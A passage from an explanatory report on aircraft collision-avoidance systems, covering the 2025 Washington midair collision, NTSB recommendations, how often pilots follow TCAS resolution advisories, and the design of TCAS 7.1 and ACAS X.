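ACAS X currently has the same low-altitude limits as TCAS. Fitting it to the jet without lowering those limits would have produced an earlier TA but still no RA. The NTSB's executive summary describes the 90 per cent figure as a reduction in the risk of a midair collision, but the laboratory measured near collisions.

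An order could have worked even that late. In the lowest band where TCAS gives RAs, the threshold is 15 seconds. By a rough calculation, if the jet's crew had received a climb order then and responded as the designers assume, they would have been about 260 feet higher at the closest point than they were. TCAS could have ordered a climb because the helicopter was below the jet. If the helicopter had been above, the safer order might have been to descend, which TCAS stops giving first as an aircraft gets lower.

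In the simulations, pilots always followed an RA, starting five seconds after it sounded. The NTSB thought flight 5342's crew would probably have followed one, since their airline had trained them to follow RAs even against a controller's instructions. But they would have had to abandon a landing during a demanding turn because of an aircraft whose crew had apparently agreed to avoid them.

### Unwanted orders on approach

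According to the FAA, visual separation often causes RAs because the logic does not allow for the smaller distances. Aircraft within 10 nautical miles of the Washington airport received about 15 RAs a month between April 2023 and March 2025. In a partly overlapping period, aeroplanes and helicopters in the area came within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. The figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that lowering the height limits for RAs could produce many more of them at a busy airport. Each could make a crew abandon a landing to avoid a helicopter that would have missed them anyway, and crews who get many such RAs may start to ignore them.

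Controllers at the airport already had a conflict alert that sounded too often. It was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision, and researchers had estimated in 2007 that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts were nuisances. The controller still reacted to the last alert within six seconds, so the frequent alerts had not made him ignore it.

ACAS X may make the trade-off easier. FAA studies found it reduced alerts by 65 per cent overall while improving safety by 20 per cent. But those studies used the existing limits, and the Washington simulations repeated a single encounter in which an order was needed, so neither shows how many unwanted orders crews would get with a limit of 300 feet. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study lower limits and require them only if they proved safe.

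On 1 March 2025, TCAS alerted crews approaching the same airport to aircraft that did not exist, and some broke off their approaches. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Secret Service and the Navy, which had been testing counter-drone equipment on a radio band close to the one TCAS uses. He said the FAA had warned them about interference, and called the episode deeply disturbing. These were false alerts rather than nuisance alerts, so better logic for judging real traffic would not necessarily prevent them. If TCAS gave orders at lower heights, such interference could also produce false orders just before landing.

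### Recommendations and legislation

The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations in January 2026. It asked the FAA to require ADS-B In with audible alerts wherever aircraft must already broadcast their position, and to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that currently must carry TCAS. It also recommended that spoken TAs include the traffic's location, and that helicopters in the busiest airspace carry the helicopter version of ACAS X once its standard was ready.

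Much of this equipment was not yet in use. Engineers had completed the ACAS X standard for airliners in 2018, but Europe did not accept it until March 2025, and no airliner was flying with it when the NTSB issued its report. The helicopter standard was still a draft.

The FAA removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport in March 2025. In November 2026, however, the National Academies committee reported that controllers there had assigned helicopters no altitudes during four days of observations. The FAA had also put "should" before every altitude on the route chart, which makes the altitudes optional in FAA usage, but the Army's agreement with the FAA still treated them as binding (AIN).

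The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which included the ADS-B In requirement, according to *Safety First & Always*, a page from the pilots' union ALPA. The NTSB objected that the House's rival bill, the ALERT Act, did not implement the ADS-B In recommendation, although the bill did set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for action on the helicopter standard. In July the Board was still urging lawmakers to reconcile the two bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

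Four congressional committees reached a final agreement on the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The bill would require ADS-B In by 2031 and reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). The equipment rule would cover military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions (Funk, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the bill. ADS-B In gives pilots earlier and clearer warnings but no orders, so requiring it would not by itself change the height at which a landing crew stops getting RAs.

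## How often pilots follow advisories, and why they do not

When engineers simulated the Washington collision, they assumed that pilots always follow a resolution advisory (RA) and start five seconds after it sounds. Real crews are less consistent. In the most widely quoted figures, from European radar data, pilots followed 38% of RAs, and another 34% were counted as flown in the opposite direction. Most of the aircraft in that 34% were climbing or descending fast when TCAS told them to level off, and had not yet done so eight seconds later. The figure therefore does not show that one crew in three does what the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen.

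### A year of advisories over Europe

The figures come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, by EUROCONTROL analysts Michalski and Drozdowski (2022). They used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder transmits each RA to radar stations on the ground, so the analysts could compare each RA with what the aircraft did next.

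The analysts found 1,084 encounters in which at least one aircraft got a resolution advisory (RA), and 1,256 first RAs. They excluded those lasting less than 8 seconds, which may be too short for a pilot to respond, leaving 1,176. About 65% of these were "Level off" orders. Another 144 were orders only to avoid certain vertical speeds, and the analysts could not judge responses to these because the radar message does not include those speeds. The published percentages therefore describe the remaining 1,032 RAs.

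*What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article in a magazine for aviation professionals, reported that pilots followed 38% of resolution advisories (RAs), responded too weakly to 24%, flew opposite to 34% and responded too strongly to 4%. The analysts got these figures with their first method, later called Method A, which follows guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the RA with the speed that the RA required. Experts soon objected to this method.

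### How a good pilot fails an eight-second test

TCAS's designers assumed that a pilot starts to respond 5 seconds after an advisory. Eight seconds after the advisory, that pilot has been manoeuvring for only 3 seconds and, at 0.25 g, has changed the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute.

That is just about enough if the aircraft was level and TCAS ordered a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, since the test allows an error of 300. But if the aircraft was descending at 1,500 feet per minute, it is still descending very slightly after 8 seconds. Method A counts this as an opposite response, even though the pilot is climbing as ordered four seconds later.

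"Level off" orders cause the same problem more often. Aircraft that were climbing when they received one averaged more than 2,100 feet per minute. From that speed, a pilot who responds as the designers assumed is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute after 8 seconds and needs more than 9 seconds to level off. When the analysts repeated the test at later times, the share of responses to these orders that Method A classed as opposite fell from 42% at 8 seconds to 22% at 12 seconds and 14% at 16 seconds.

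Method B, added in 2021, calculates the vertical speed that the pilot assumed in the system's design could have reached by the time of the test. A crew passes if it has done about as well. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed by more than 300 feet per minute in the wrong direction.

| First RA | Number | Followed, Method A | Followed, Method B | Opposite, Method A | Opposite, Method B |
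|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 30% | 18% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 34% | 6% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 63% | 42% | 0.1% |
| All three | 1,029 | 38% | 55% | 34% | 1% |

Under Method B, another 31% of crews responded in the right direction but too weakly, 9% did not respond and 4% responded too strongly. The analysts' summary table for Method B covers only 894 RAs, apparently because it leaves out "Level off" orders that lasted less than 16 seconds. Their breakdown by the aircraft's vertical movement covers all 1,029 RAs and gives the same overall percentages.

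Of the 348 responses that Method A classed as opposite, 315 were to "Level off" orders. In such cases, according to the 2020 article, the crew had increased the vertical speed instead of reducing it. Under Method B, only one crew had clearly done so.

However, Method B is too lenient in one respect. If an aircraft is descending when TCAS orders a climb and it keeps descending, Method B records no response, although the aircraft is moving against its RA. In the breakdown, 18 of the 270 aircraft with a climb or descend order either turned the wrong way or kept going the wrong way without slowing noticeably, as did 32 of the 759 told to level off. Together they make up about 5% of the total, far less than 34% but several times more than 1%.

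The radar data also limit how precisely a response can be judged. Positions update every 4 seconds, so an RA may have started a few seconds before the radar recorded it, which gives the pilot extra time in the test. The software that tracks aircraft for controllers also smooths the data and can lag behind a change in vertical speed, which can make a prompt response look late. Recordings from the aircraft would settle many cases, but airlines rarely share them.

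### Climb and descend orders

Allowing for reaction time improves the results much less for climb and descend orders. Even under Method B, crews fully followed only about a third of them. By Method A, of the 81 aircraft whose climb or descend orders lasted at least 16 seconds, 45 were still moving too slowly in the right direction at that point and 11 were moving the wrong way. These long RAs may understate how often crews comply, since an RA can end sooner when a crew responds well.

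Crews in level flight complied least often. Of 38 level aircraft that received a TCAS advisory to climb or descend, 24 had not responded after 8 seconds and only two had fully complied. The group is small, but the result is striking because a level aircraft has no vertical movement to reverse first. Crews complied more often when the advisory matched the direction they were already moving. For example, 40% of climbing aircraft followed an advisory to climb, compared with 25% of descending aircraft given the same advisory.

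To see what difference compliance made, Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and 1 nautical mile horizontally, and included only aircraft whose RA never changed. Among crews given climb or descend orders, the seven who complied under Method B had an average vertical gap of about 460 feet. The 26 who did not respond averaged about 280 feet, and one of them had a gap of only 24 feet. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are small, and nobody knows how close each pair would have come without TCAS.

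Airline crews complied more often than others. Under Method B, 59% of them fully followed their RAs, compared with 51% of cargo crews, 41% of military and miscellaneous crews and 40% of business jet crews. The cargo figure is uncertain because it is based on only 35 RAs. Compliance varied little by country of registration or between Airbus and Boeing crews.

Crews can also climb or descend too far. This happened in 63 of the 138 cases where a second RA told the crew to level off, usually because the aircraft had already moved far enough. The analysts thought pilots may hesitate to stop a climb or descent that has been taking them away from the other aircraft. Going too far can bring them into conflict with a third aircraft.

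In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, about one in 50 could not receive RAs for some or all of the flight. Of these, 696 spent at least 5 minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. The analysts believed that most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The other 1,715 had no working TCAS, which the rules allow for a limited number of days after a fault.

### Why other studies give different figures

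Estimates of how often pilots fail to follow RAs have ranged from 1% to well over half.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| European radar, Method A | 38% followed, 24% too weak, 34% opposite |
| European radar, Method B | 55% followed, 31% too weak, 9% no response, 1% opposite |
| Boston-area radar | 13% full response, 64% partial, 23% opposite |
| European en-route data from 2011 | 21% wrong vertical speed, 11% no reaction, 3% opposite |
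| Survey of pilots, 2016 | about 11% not followed |
| IATA's keyword searches of databases | 4% not followed worldwide, 1% in Europe |

The Boston figures come from *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), by James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. To count as a full response, a pilot had to start within 5 seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. That standard suits climb and descend orders, and the European results for those orders under Method A are similar to Boston's. Pilots followed 24% of them, responded too weakly to 61% and flew the opposite way in 12%. The difference between Boston's 13% and Europe's 38% therefore comes partly from the many "Level off" orders in the European data. American rules also let pilots disregard an RA in some cases when they can see the other aircraft, so some of the Boston pilots may not have broken any rule.

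The lowest figures for non-compliance come from searching databases for keywords without examining each event. Such a search can find a crew that openly disregarded an RA but will usually miss one that climbed too slowly without realising it.

The survey has a similar weakness. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes an online survey of 3,800 pilots that the organisation ran with IATA. Of these, 1,387 had experienced an RA in the previous five years, and 1,321 of those said how many, for a total of at least 2,048. Asked whether they had been involved in an RA that was impossible to follow or "not precisely followed", 194 said yes, but only 139 of them said how many. EUROCONTROL assumed that the other 55 would have answered in the same proportions and so estimated 229 such RAs, or 11% of the 2,048.

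The 15% figure sometimes given beside it is the share of pilots who had been involved in at least one such event. Neither figure is exact, because the highest answer pilots could give was "3 or more", two pilots from one cockpit could report the same event, and the pilots chose whether to take part.

The survey and the radar data agree better than the figures of 11% and 45% suggest. Among pilots who described an RA they had not followed, 46% had not manoeuvred, 35% had manoeuvred too little, 13% too much and 6% in the opposite direction. The comparison below applies these shares to the 11%.

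| Response | Share of RAs, from the survey | Share of RAs, from European radar (Method B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% |
| Too weak | 4% | 31% |
| Excessive | 1% | 4% |
| Opposite | under 1% | 1% |

Most of the disagreement is about weak responses. A pilot knows whether he ignored an advisory, but one who reaches only 900 feet per minute when the advisory called for 1,500 may well remember following it. So the survey is better evidence about deliberate decisions than about how well pilots fly the manoeuvre.

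### The reasons pilots give

In the survey, 131 pilots gave a reason for not following an RA.

| Reason | Pilots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the other aircraft, or avoided it by eye | 59 | 45% |
| RA ended before they could respond | 20 | 15% |
| Close to the ground | 14 | 11% |
| Did not trust the RA | 6 | 5% |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 6 | 5% |
| Controller's contrary instruction | 5 | 4% |
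| Heard the other pilot reacting | 4 | 3% |
| Other reasons | 17 | 13% |

Having the traffic in sight was by far the most common reason for not following an RA. Pilots gave this reason most often near the ground, with 32 below 3,000 feet and only six above FL200. Among the events that pilots described in detail, unfollowed RAs made up about a third of those below 3,000 feet, compared with 7% of those above FL200.

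Michalski and Drozdowski thought that their radar data contradicted the common belief that pilots disregard RAs mainly at low altitude, because many crews also failed to comply higher up. But in the same data, opposite responses were more common at low altitude. Twelve seconds after a climb RA, long enough for a pilot responding as the designers assumed to reverse an ordinary descent, 12 of 41 aircraft below FL100 were descending, compared with 3 of 50 above it. Weak responses were common at every height. This pattern is consistent with low-flying crews often deciding to rely on their eyes, and crews at cruising levels more often trying to follow the RA but doing it poorly.

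Pilots relying on sight can misjudge another aircraft's position even at low speed. In one case that EUROCONTROL describes, the pilot of an Avro RJ100 airliner descended against a climb RA because he thought an ultralight was already above him, when it was actually 200 feet below.

Only five pilots gave a controller's contrary instruction as their reason, which was the situation at Yaizu and Überlingen. Accident reports can therefore give a misleading picture of everyday non-compliance. Most crews who disregard an RA do not manoeuvre at all, but a controller's contrary instruction can lead a crew to manoeuvre opposite to the RA, which is more dangerous.

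Other crews expect the conflict to resolve itself, for example when TCAS tells them to level off shortly before they would have done so anyway. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a widely held view that pilots often delay their response until they reach the assigned level. Their data are consistent with this view but do not prove it. Of 66 descending crews whose response to a "Level off" order was too weak after 8 seconds, 35 were complying fully after 12 seconds.

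An RA can also look wrong to a pilot watching the traffic display. A Boeing 777 captain received an RA to descend through the altitude of a climbing business jet. He levelled off instead because he feared that descending would bring him closer to it. Like the controller in Geneva in 2011, he was judging by the aircraft's current positions instead of their predicted ones.

EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of the reasons pilots gave for not following RAs might be legitimate. If so, pilots disregard about 7% of RAs without a valid reason, rather than 11%. However, the list of possibly legitimate reasons is generous. It includes the six pilots who did not trust the RA, although ICAO's rules contain no exception for distrust. It also includes all 14 who said they were close to the ground, although ICAO gives priority to a ground proximity warning, not to low height alone.

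### Surprise and rare practice

RAs are rare. The European data in the 2020 article give a rate of one per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years. The rate in the survey is almost the same, with 2,048 RAs among 3,800 pilots in five years. Pilots therefore learn most of what they know about responding to an RA in the simulator.

Instructors often tell pilots in advance when a simulator exercise will include an RA. Of the pilots who described an RA they had followed, 46% said this happened in their training, compared with 58% of those who described an RA they had not followed. EUROCONTROL concluded that pilots respond better in flight if their training includes surprise. That is plausible, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, but the survey did not assign pilots to different kinds of training. Airlines that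 give their crews unannounced RAs may also train them better in other ways.

Pilots who had trained recently were also more likely to follow their RAs. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski report that 75% of the pilots who followed their RA had trained on TCAS in the previous six months, compared with 64% of those who did not follow it. The lack of a preceding traffic advisory seems to have made little difference. It was missing for about 20% of the RAs that pilots followed and 24% of those they did not, a difference that could easily be chance.

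Pilots also practise some orders much more than others. In the survey, 2,333 pilots had practised "Climb" and 2,254 "Descend", but only 1,579 had practised "Level off", the most common order in European airspace. Some of the others had practised "Adjust vertical speed", which "Level off" replaced because pilots sometimes responded by increasing their vertical speed. Fewer than 1,000 had practised an order that took them through the other aircraft's altitude, and none reported practising a reversal.

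Reversals and strengthened advisories are rare, but they leave pilots the least time to think. Few crews in the radar data received one, and more than half of those crews did not follow it correctly.

### Trust and false alarms

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it could help. By these definitions, a crew misuses TCAS if it stops looking out of the window because the system is on board, and disuses it if it ignores a sound RA. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

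John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) describes trust as well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. The paper also distinguishes trust in a whole system from trust in one of its parts or on a particular occasion. This matters for TCAS because a pilot may trust it in general and still doubt an RA about an aircraft he can see on a parallel approach.

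A well-informed pilot could believe that an RA is probably unnecessary, since most turn out to be, but that does not justify disregarding it, because an unneeded climb does much less harm than a collision. To calibrate his response to RAs, the pilot needs accurate beliefs about how often TCAS is right and how much worse it is to ignore a necessary RA than to follow an unnecessary one.

The "cry wolf" effect is the idea that repeated false alarms make people ignore real ones. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Participants worked on another task while alarms of differing reliability went off. About nine in ten responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Someone who does this and expects a quarter of alarms to be real ignores most of them, including most of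 the real ones.

Evidence from working controllers is less clear. Christopher Wickens and colleagues, in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), examined 495 conflict alerts at American en-route centres, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded. They may have known which alerts to disregard because they could see the traffic on radar and knew their own plan for it. A pilot with an RA has much less information and less time.

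The data on RAs give only limited support to a cry wolf effect. Six of the 131 pilots gave distrust as their reason, although some of those who relied on their eyes may also have thought the RA unnecessary. European crews complied best with "Level off" orders, which are often unnecessary, and worse with climb and descend orders. If experience of needless alerts were the main influence, crews should have complied worst with "Level off" orders. But levelling off is also easier and usually matches what the crew already planned to do, so this comparison cannot rule out the effect.

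Few pilots get enough RAs to learn from their own experience that most are unnecessary. They are more likely to learn this from colleagues, or at the few airports where visual approaches and crossing traffic regularly produce RAs. A cry wolf effect could be strong at those airports and still be hard to detect in continent-wide figures.

### Why ignoring an order usually seems harmless

Even a pilot who trusts TCAS may disregard an RA once, come to no harm, and wrongly conclude that disregarding RAs is safe. Most European RAs come while the aircraft still have their full required separation. In the radar study, the aircraft later passed within 1,000 feet and 1 nautical mile of each other in 87 cases, roughly one in ten of the RAs eligible for that part of the analysis. Most of those aircraft were not about to collide either, since 1,000 feet is the normal vertical separation at most levels.

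Nobody knows what share of RAs prevent a collision, because that would require knowing how each encounter would have ended without TCAS. Suppose it is one in 1,000. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year for 30 years would get about three RAs. If he ignored all three and the other crews did nothing to avoid him, he would still have a 99.7% chance of finishing his career without a collision. If the share were one in 100, his chance would still be 97%.

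The same assumptions can be applied to the whole airspace in the study, which had 1,084 encounters a year. If no crew responded, there would be about one collision a year if one RA in 1,000 were necessary, and about 11 if one in 100 were. No airline or regulator could accept that risk, although an individual pilot could never detect it from their own flights.

The outcomes for real crews who did not comply are just as misleading. Under Method B, 104 of the 1,029 crews had either not responded or gone the wrong way after 8 seconds, and no collisions were reported among them. That does not show that their RAs were unnecessary. If 3% of such crews were on course for a collision, the chance of seeing no collisions in 104 cases would still be about 4%. In some encounters, the other crew may also have moved out of the way.

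Michalski and Drozdowski warned against concluding that opposite responses are safer. Among climbing aircraft that were told to level off and later passed close to another aircraft, those that Method A classed as opposite did have a larger average vertical gap, 872 feet compared with 615 feet for those that complied. But many of the crews classed as opposite had levelled off late, and the aircraft often reached their closest point long after the RA, when the early response no longer made much difference.

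Serious incidents give the opposite impression. EUROCONTROL examined 90 serious en-route losses of separation, seven of them in the most severe category. In two of those, a crew had not followed an RA, and only luck prevented a collision. Investigators see the cases that ended badly or nearly did, while pilots mostly see the ordinary ones. An airline that reviews flight data after every RA can tell pilots when they responded late or too weakly, even if nothing went wrong.

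## Advisory systems redesigned for pilots who may not obey

Rules and training are meant to make crews follow their resolution advisories (RAs). Engineers have also changed the equipment so that a crew that does not follow its RA puts the other aircraft in less danger. Pilots are still responsible for flying the manoeuvre, but engineers designed the newer systems without assuming that they would.

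### Why TCAS did not reverse its orders

If TCAS issues a climb RA to one aircraft and a descend RA to the other, and both descend, the obvious remedy is to swap the RAs. The two Japanese jets near Yaizu carried software version 6.04a, which could reverse an RA only when the other aircraft lacked TCAS II, so it could not reverse theirs.

Version 7.0, which both aircraft over Überlingen carried, allowed reversals between equipped aircraft. The BFU lists the conditions:

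- At least 9 seconds had passed since the first RA.
- At least 4 seconds remained before the predicted collision.
- The new direction would produce more vertical separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The designers wanted to keep reversals rare so that pilots would trust the system. But one condition could block a reversal when two aircraft descended together. TCAS could tell the Boeing to climb only if the Boeing was more than 100 feet above the Tupolev. By following their "Increase descent" order, the Boeing's crew closed the small gap between the aircraft and made a reversal less likely.

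According to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), engineers had developed a correction to the reversal logic in 2000, two years before the collision. EUROCONTROL's specialists simulated the accident with this correction for the BFU. In the simulation, TCAS reversed the RAs, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed the new order. The Tupolev's crew were already descending, as their new order would have required.

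The separation would have depended on when the reversal came. At 21:35:10, TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend faster. If it had instead ordered "Climb, climb NOW" and the captain had responded as the designers assume, the Boeing would have passed more than 1,200 feet above the Tupolev. If the reversal had come ten seconds later, the gap would have been only about 400 feet.

### Checking whether a crew complies

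Version 7.1 revised this change. The article *TCAS II version 7.1* explains that the software monitors whether both aircraft are following their RAs. If only one is, TCAS reverses that aircraft's RA. It can also reverse an RA when the other aircraft has no TCAS and moves in the same vertical direction. According to the ACAS II Bulletin, version 7.1 can reverse RAs in encounters like the one near Yaizu.

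FlightGlobal reported that researchers had found eight cases besides Überlingen in which the old logic failed, all in Europe over five years, and that only chance had prevented a collision in each. EUROCONTROL estimated that this fault and a confusing voice command together created a risk of about one collision per 100 million flight hours, ten times the tolerable rate for equipment faults. Another estimate was nearly three times higher, or one collision in European airspace every three years. At the same traffic level, EUROCONTROL's figure would mean one about every eight years.

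Even so, ICAO's deadline for updating existing units was January 2017, about 17 years after engineers developed the first version of the correction. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS is slow to change because its many hand-written rules interact, so a small change can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

Version 7.1 still has to detect that a crew is not complying before it can respond, which takes time. The reversal then requires the complying crew to change direction, a manoeuvre that pilots rarely practise.

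### From "adjust vertical speed" to "level off"

The command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was confusing. It always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, at no more than 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute, depending on the resolution advisory. But the voice gave neither the direction nor the target, so the pilot had to read both from the instruments. NBAA (2012) reported that pilots often increased their vertical speed instead.

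Version 7.1 replaced all four orders with "Level off, level off". EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, specifies that they should level off promptly without waiting for the next flight level. The order is stricter than some encounters need, since a slower climb might have been enough, but a pilot can follow it without first working out a target. Crews almost never made the old mistake in the later European radar data.

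### What one crew's response is worth to the other

ICAO's technical standard for the equipment limits the remaining collision risk relative to the risk without it. The limits assume that a crew follows its own RA, and they vary with what the other aircraft does.

| Other aircraft | Maximum remaining collision risk |
|---|---|
| Has TCAS II, and its crew responds | 4% |
| Has no TCAS II | 18% |
| Has TCAS II, but its crew does not respond | 32% |

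By these limits, an equipped aircraft whose crew does not respond is more dangerous than an unequipped one. If half the crews of equipped aircraft did not respond, the average limit would be 18%, the same as if none of those aircraft had TCAS.

TCAS does better than these limits in simulations. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that it cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 (to about 12% of the original risk) when one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 (to about 2%) when both have it and both crews respond.

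Neither set of figures covers weak or opposite responses. A weak response adds some separation, so the remaining risk should usually fall between the values for a full response and no response. An opposite response should be worse than no response, unless TCAS reverses the RAs in time.

### Showing the order to controllers

Another proposal was to show RAs on controllers' screens, so that controllers would not contradict them. According to the article *RA Downlink*, Danish investigators suggested considering this in 2001, after an incident in Copenhagen. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, requested it in *ACAS Improvements* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference. In 2004 the BFU recommended that ICAO start developing it, using transponders' data links or ADS-B.

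In November 2003, EUROCONTROL had 30 controllers from ten European centres test a display that showed them pilots' resolution advisories (RAs), and most saw clear benefits, according to its *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009). In a later simulation, controllers gave instructions that contradicted an RA only when their screens did not show it. The display did not make them worse at separating other traffic.

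EUROCONTROL's research project, which ended in 2007, found the display technically feasible but had too little data to quantify its benefits (*Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project*). A trial in Langen, Germany, also confirmed that it was feasible. But the simulator could not reproduce authentic RAs, and the trial did not settle what procedure controllers should follow or how much safety would improve, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller* (2014).

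The main difficulty is who is responsible before the pilot reports the RA. *TCAS philosophies* (ATC Watcher, 2007), an anonymous controller's post on a pilots' forum, cites a study by the company QinetiQ that found controllers would learn of an RA after about 9 seconds by data link, compared with 29 seconds by radio. For the 20 seconds in between, the controller would know about the RA but still be responsible for separating the aircraft. A controller who said nothing would be relying on a crew that might not respond, and the display would show only what TCAS had ordered.

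With a nine-second delay, RAs would also have reached controllers late in the cases described earlier. Near Bern in 2011, the business jet's RA would have appeared on the Geneva controller's screen just as he told its crew to descend. Over Überlingen, the RAs would have appeared about two seconds after the controller repeated his order. He would then have had 27 seconds to withdraw it, if he had still been looking at the screen.

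The countries that now show RAs to controllers still do so without an ICAO procedure.

### Replacing the rules with a table

In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor to TCAS, now called ACAS X (Holland, 2013). Its engineers specify how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and how undesirable each outcome is, instead of writing rules for each kind of encounter. A computer calculates the best advisory for every situation in advance and stores the results in a table. Kochenderfer (2010) described an early version that balanced a penalty for alerting against a penalty for collision. Kochenderfer (2011) added advisories that strengthen or reverse earlier ones, and modeled pilots whose responses vary.

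According to Katz and colleagues, the table for vertical advisories describes each situation, or state, with five variables:

- the difference in altitude between the aircraft
- the vertical speed of the system's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft
- the advisory already in force
- the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally

The possible actions are the same vertical advisories that TCAS II uses, or no advisory.

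In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer set the penalty for a near collision at 1, a new alert at 0.01, a strengthened advisory at 0.009 and a reversal at 0.01. With these values, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. The system also receives a tiny reward for every second without an alert, so that it stops alerting once the danger is over. These were research values. The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months adjusting its design to balance safety against unnecessary alerts.

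The computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the end of the encounter. When no time remains, the cost is 1 if the aircraft are in conflict and 0 if they are not. The computer then calculates the costs with one second left, then two, and so on:

J<sub>k</sub>(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J<sub>k−1</sub>(s′, a′)

Here J is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s with k seconds left. C is the immediate cost of that action, and T is the probability that it leads to state s′ one second later. For each possible next state, the formula uses the expected cost of the best action a′, so the expected cost of waiting accounts for the chance to alert later.

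In flight, the system only has to look up the penalties and choose the action with the lowest one. Because its measurements are uncertain, it considers several possible states and weights their penalties by how likely each state is. To coordinate with another aircraft, it adds a very large penalty to any advisory in the forbidden direction.

The table's entries can differ from the rules a person might write. If two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still far apart, the best action may be to wait until it is clearer which will be higher. If a collision is too close for a climb or descent to prevent it, the table contains no alert.

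### A pilot who responds with some probability

TCAS II assumes that pilots respond to an advisory after a fixed 5-second delay. In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's model, a pilot who has not yet responded has a one-in-six chance of doing so each second. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but about a third of pilots have not responded by then, and 13% have not responded after 10 seconds.

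The model also covers changes to an advisory. If a pilot is descending as ordered and the system reverses the advisory to a climb, the pilot has a one-in-four chance each second of following the new order. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared two assumptions about pilots who do not follow it, first that they stop responding altogether and second that they carry on with the old order. Under the second assumption, the best policy reverses advisories in more situations, because a pilot who keeps descending towards the other aircraft needs more time to switch to a climb.

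The system cannot observe the pilot's intentions, so it infers them from the aircraft's movement. Every second, it compares the measured vertical speed with the speeds expected if the pilot is following the advisory and if the pilot is not, then updates the probability of each. The calculation that chooses the advisory also accounts for the pilot's response, so the system does not need the special rules that version 7.1 uses to detect an aircraft moving against its advisory.

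A simplified example shows how the pilot's reliability affects when to alert. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two aircraft are heading for a conflict, and the system will know for certain in 10 seconds. An alert now gives the pilot 20 one-second chances to respond, and any response in time prevents the conflict. Waiting leaves only 10 chances, but avoids a needless alert in the 90% of cases where there is no danger. If an alert costs 0.01, a conflict costs 1 and the pilot responds with probability p each second, the expected costs are:

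alert now = 0.01 + 0.1 × (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>

wait = 0.1 × [0.01 + (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>]

| Chance of a response each second | Cost of alerting now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | Wait |
| 1 in 4 | 0.0103 | 0.0066 | Wait |
| 1 in 6 | 0.0126 | 0.0172 | Alert now |
| 1 in 20 | 0.0458 | 0.0609 | Alert now |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0918 | 0.0914 | Wait |

If the pilot responds reliably, the system can wait to see whether the danger is real. Once the chance that the pilot will respond in any given second falls below about one in five, the system should alert immediately, because the pilot too often fails to respond to a late alert. Below about one in 95, a response is so unlikely that the benefit of an early alert no longer outweighs its drawbacks.

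The margins between options can be small in the full model too. In one simulated encounter, the expected penalty was 0.044 for an order to descend, 0.055 for an order to climb and 0.046 for no alert, so the system ordered a descent. The alert itself accounted for 0.01 of the 0.044, so the chance of a near collision was at most about 3.4%.

Systems designed for pilots who may not obey tend to alert earlier, and earlier alerts are more often unnecessary. The model uses a fixed probability that pilots respond, so it does not account for the possibility that unnecessary alerts make them less likely to do so.

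### Test results and approval

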